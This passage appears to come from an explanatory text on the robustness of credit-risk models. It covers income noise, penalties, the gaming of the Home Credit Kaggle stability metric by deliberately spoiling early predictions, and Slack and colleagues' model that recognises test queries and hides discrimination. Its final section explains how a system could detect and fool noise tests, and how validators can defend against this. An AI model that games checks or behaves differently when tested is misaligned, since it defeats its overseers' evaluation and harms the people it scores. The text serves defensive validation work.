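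Verifying incomes doesn't make the model less accurate, but it takes staff time and slows down applications. The lender can save much of that time by checking only the incomes that could change a decision. In the invented default model from the start, an applicant who reports $64,000 and pays $900 a month on debts has a predicted risk of 0.166, below the cut-off of 0.18. If she has overstated her income by 10%, her predicted risk at her true income is 0.191, so the lender should ask for a payslip. Someone with the same debts who reports $90,000 has a predicted risk of 0.095. Correcting the same overstatement would raise it only to 0.112, so the lender can approve that loan without checking the income.

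If a lender trained its model on unverified incomes that applicants typically overstated, switching to verified incomes will make new applicants look too risky, because the verified figures will be lower. The lender should check log-loss on verified applications and probably refit the model.

Grouping incomes into bands does worse here than doing nothing, even when the data contain the errors. It discards differences within each band, and errors this large often move people into another band. Grouping is more useful against extreme errors, because a recorded income of $8 million is treated the same as any other in the top band. Capping incomes at a high but plausible value, which Sudjianto and Zhang suggest for outliers, gives much of the same protection and loses less information.

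A constraint on direction has no effect in this example because the model already predicts higher repayment as income rises. With boosted trees, it could remove a jagged response. The lender can measure the resulting loss in predictive performance by comparing AUC and log-loss on held-back loans with and without the constraint. A constrained model can still respond too steeply, as Hall's model did to a single late payment.

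A stronger penalty on income helps only if the errors in income are large enough. Cutting the coefficient from 0.30 to 0.24 improves the model only when those errors exceed a third of a standard deviation. When they are smaller, the cut makes the model less accurate. If inputs are correlated, the penalty may also move weight to another fragile input, so the noise test has to cover such inputs too.

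Splitting the weight between income and deposits works better than replacing income with deposits, whether or not the errors appear, because even a noisy income figure contains some information that deposits lack. Before using deposits, the lender should confirm that deposit data will be available when it makes the decision, and consider how easily applicants could inflate their deposits by moving money between their own accounts.

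Removing the input halves the model's explanatory power here. Removal is right for a leaked input, because the accuracy it seemed to add was not real, but it is a poor response to an input that is useful and somewhat unreliable. The refitted model may also form new fragile combinations of the remaining inputs, as Crawford and colleagues' image networks did.

Sometimes the noise test indicates a problem with the whole model rather than with one input. For boosted trees, Sudjianto and Zhang then suggest pruning the trees, stopping training earlier or averaging several models.

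### The Home Credit competition

Lenders may want to combine accuracy and stability into one score, but developers can then raise the score without improving the model. This happened in 2024, when the consumer lender Home Credit ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Entrants predicted defaults, mainly among people with little credit history, and the organisers wanted models that stayed accurate over time. They calculated the Gini for each week of loans, fitted a straight line through the weekly figures, and scored each entry as

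score = mean weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, a) − 0.5 × s

Here a is the slope of the line and s is the standard deviation of the weekly figures around it. An upward slope adds nothing to the score. If the Gini falls by 0.001 a week, the entry's score drops by 0.088, the amount the Gini itself would lose over 88 weeks at that rate.

Suppose an entry's Gini falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.50 over 41 weeks. The table compares it with a better model and with a version of the same entry in which the entrant deliberately made the earlier predictions worse.

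| Entry | Mean weekly Gini | Slope per week | Slope penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | −0.0025 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Better by 0.02 every week | 0.57 | −0.0025 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Spoiled to 0.50 every week | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The spoiled entry matches the original in the last week and is worse in every other week, yet its score is 0.17 higher. Lowering only the first week's Gini by 0.10 also raises the score. It reduces the mean by 0.002 and adds 0.007 to the penalty for scatter, but it cuts the slope penalty by 0.031.

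Because the Gini depends only on the ranking, an entrant has to damage the ranking, for example by setting many of the lower predictions in the early weeks to zero so that they tie. Subtracting the same amount from every prediction in a week would not change the Gini.

A competitor's account, Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, confirms that entrants adjusted their test scores to cancel the slope penalty. The data-science blog Coggle数据科学 (2024), in *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论*, describes the trick as doing worse in the first half of the test period and better in the second. It also reports that the organisers planned to spend two weeks changing the test data to resemble real lending more closely, since a model in use has access only to past predictions and results. They extended the deadline and warned that they probably could not rescore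 earlier entries.

The organisers also considered new formulas, including the mean weekly Gini minus 0.9 times its standard deviation. Under this formula, the original entry described above would score 0.523 and the spoiled one 0.500, so flattening the whole series would no longer raise the score. Spoiling only the best few weeks would still raise it, but by less than 0.001. The organisers did not promise to adopt any of the proposals, and *Predicting Loan Default*, Medina and Kong's (2024) slides on the competition, still gave the original formula in late April.

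Medina and Kong's best model had a test AUC of 0.778, equivalent to a Gini of 0.557, and a stability score of 0.521. Much of the 0.036 gap between the Gini and the stability score could be due to chance rather than decline, because only about 3% of the loans defaulted and each weekly Gini depends on few defaulters. If chance alone moved the weekly figures by 0.03 in the 41-week example, a stable model would lose about 0.029 on average. A lender that uses a score like this should first calculate how much a stable model would lose by chance.

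### Models that pass only the test

A developer can game a lender's own noise test in similar ways. If the developer moves every predicted probability halfway towards the average default rate, ArPPV (the average movement under noise) halves and AUC stays the same. Log-loss would normally get worse, which is a good reason to report all three measures.

A more elaborate trick makes a model behave differently when someone is testing it. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 against SHAP and LIME, which both query a model with altered rows of data. Many of these rows don't resemble real people's data, so a second model can learn to recognise them. Slack's system used a discriminatory model for real people and a harmless one for altered rows, and the explanations often failed to reveal the discrimination.

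ArPPV is harder to game in this way because it compares each noisy copy with the original row, so switching to a different model for the copies would change the prediction. But a system could match each copy to the nearest genuine record and return the prediction for that record. It could identify the copies by an age of 35.4, or a debt ratio that doesn't match the income. Rounding values and recomputing linked inputs therefore makes a test harder to detect as well as more realistic.

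Honest developers can cause a similar problem by adjusting a model until it passes a test they know in advance. The image network of Kurakin and colleagues likewise learned to withstand only the attack used in training. Validators should tell developers which kinds of error matter, but withhold some loans, the exact noise and at least one type of change, such as a dropped zero. Developers learn something about the test from every reported result, so validators should test a resubmitted model on new loans with new noise.

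Validators can also compare nearly identical real applications, such as two from the same person a week apart, instead of altering rows. A system can't detect this test because both applications are genuine. This is especially useful for models bought from a supplier that doesn't disclose its code.
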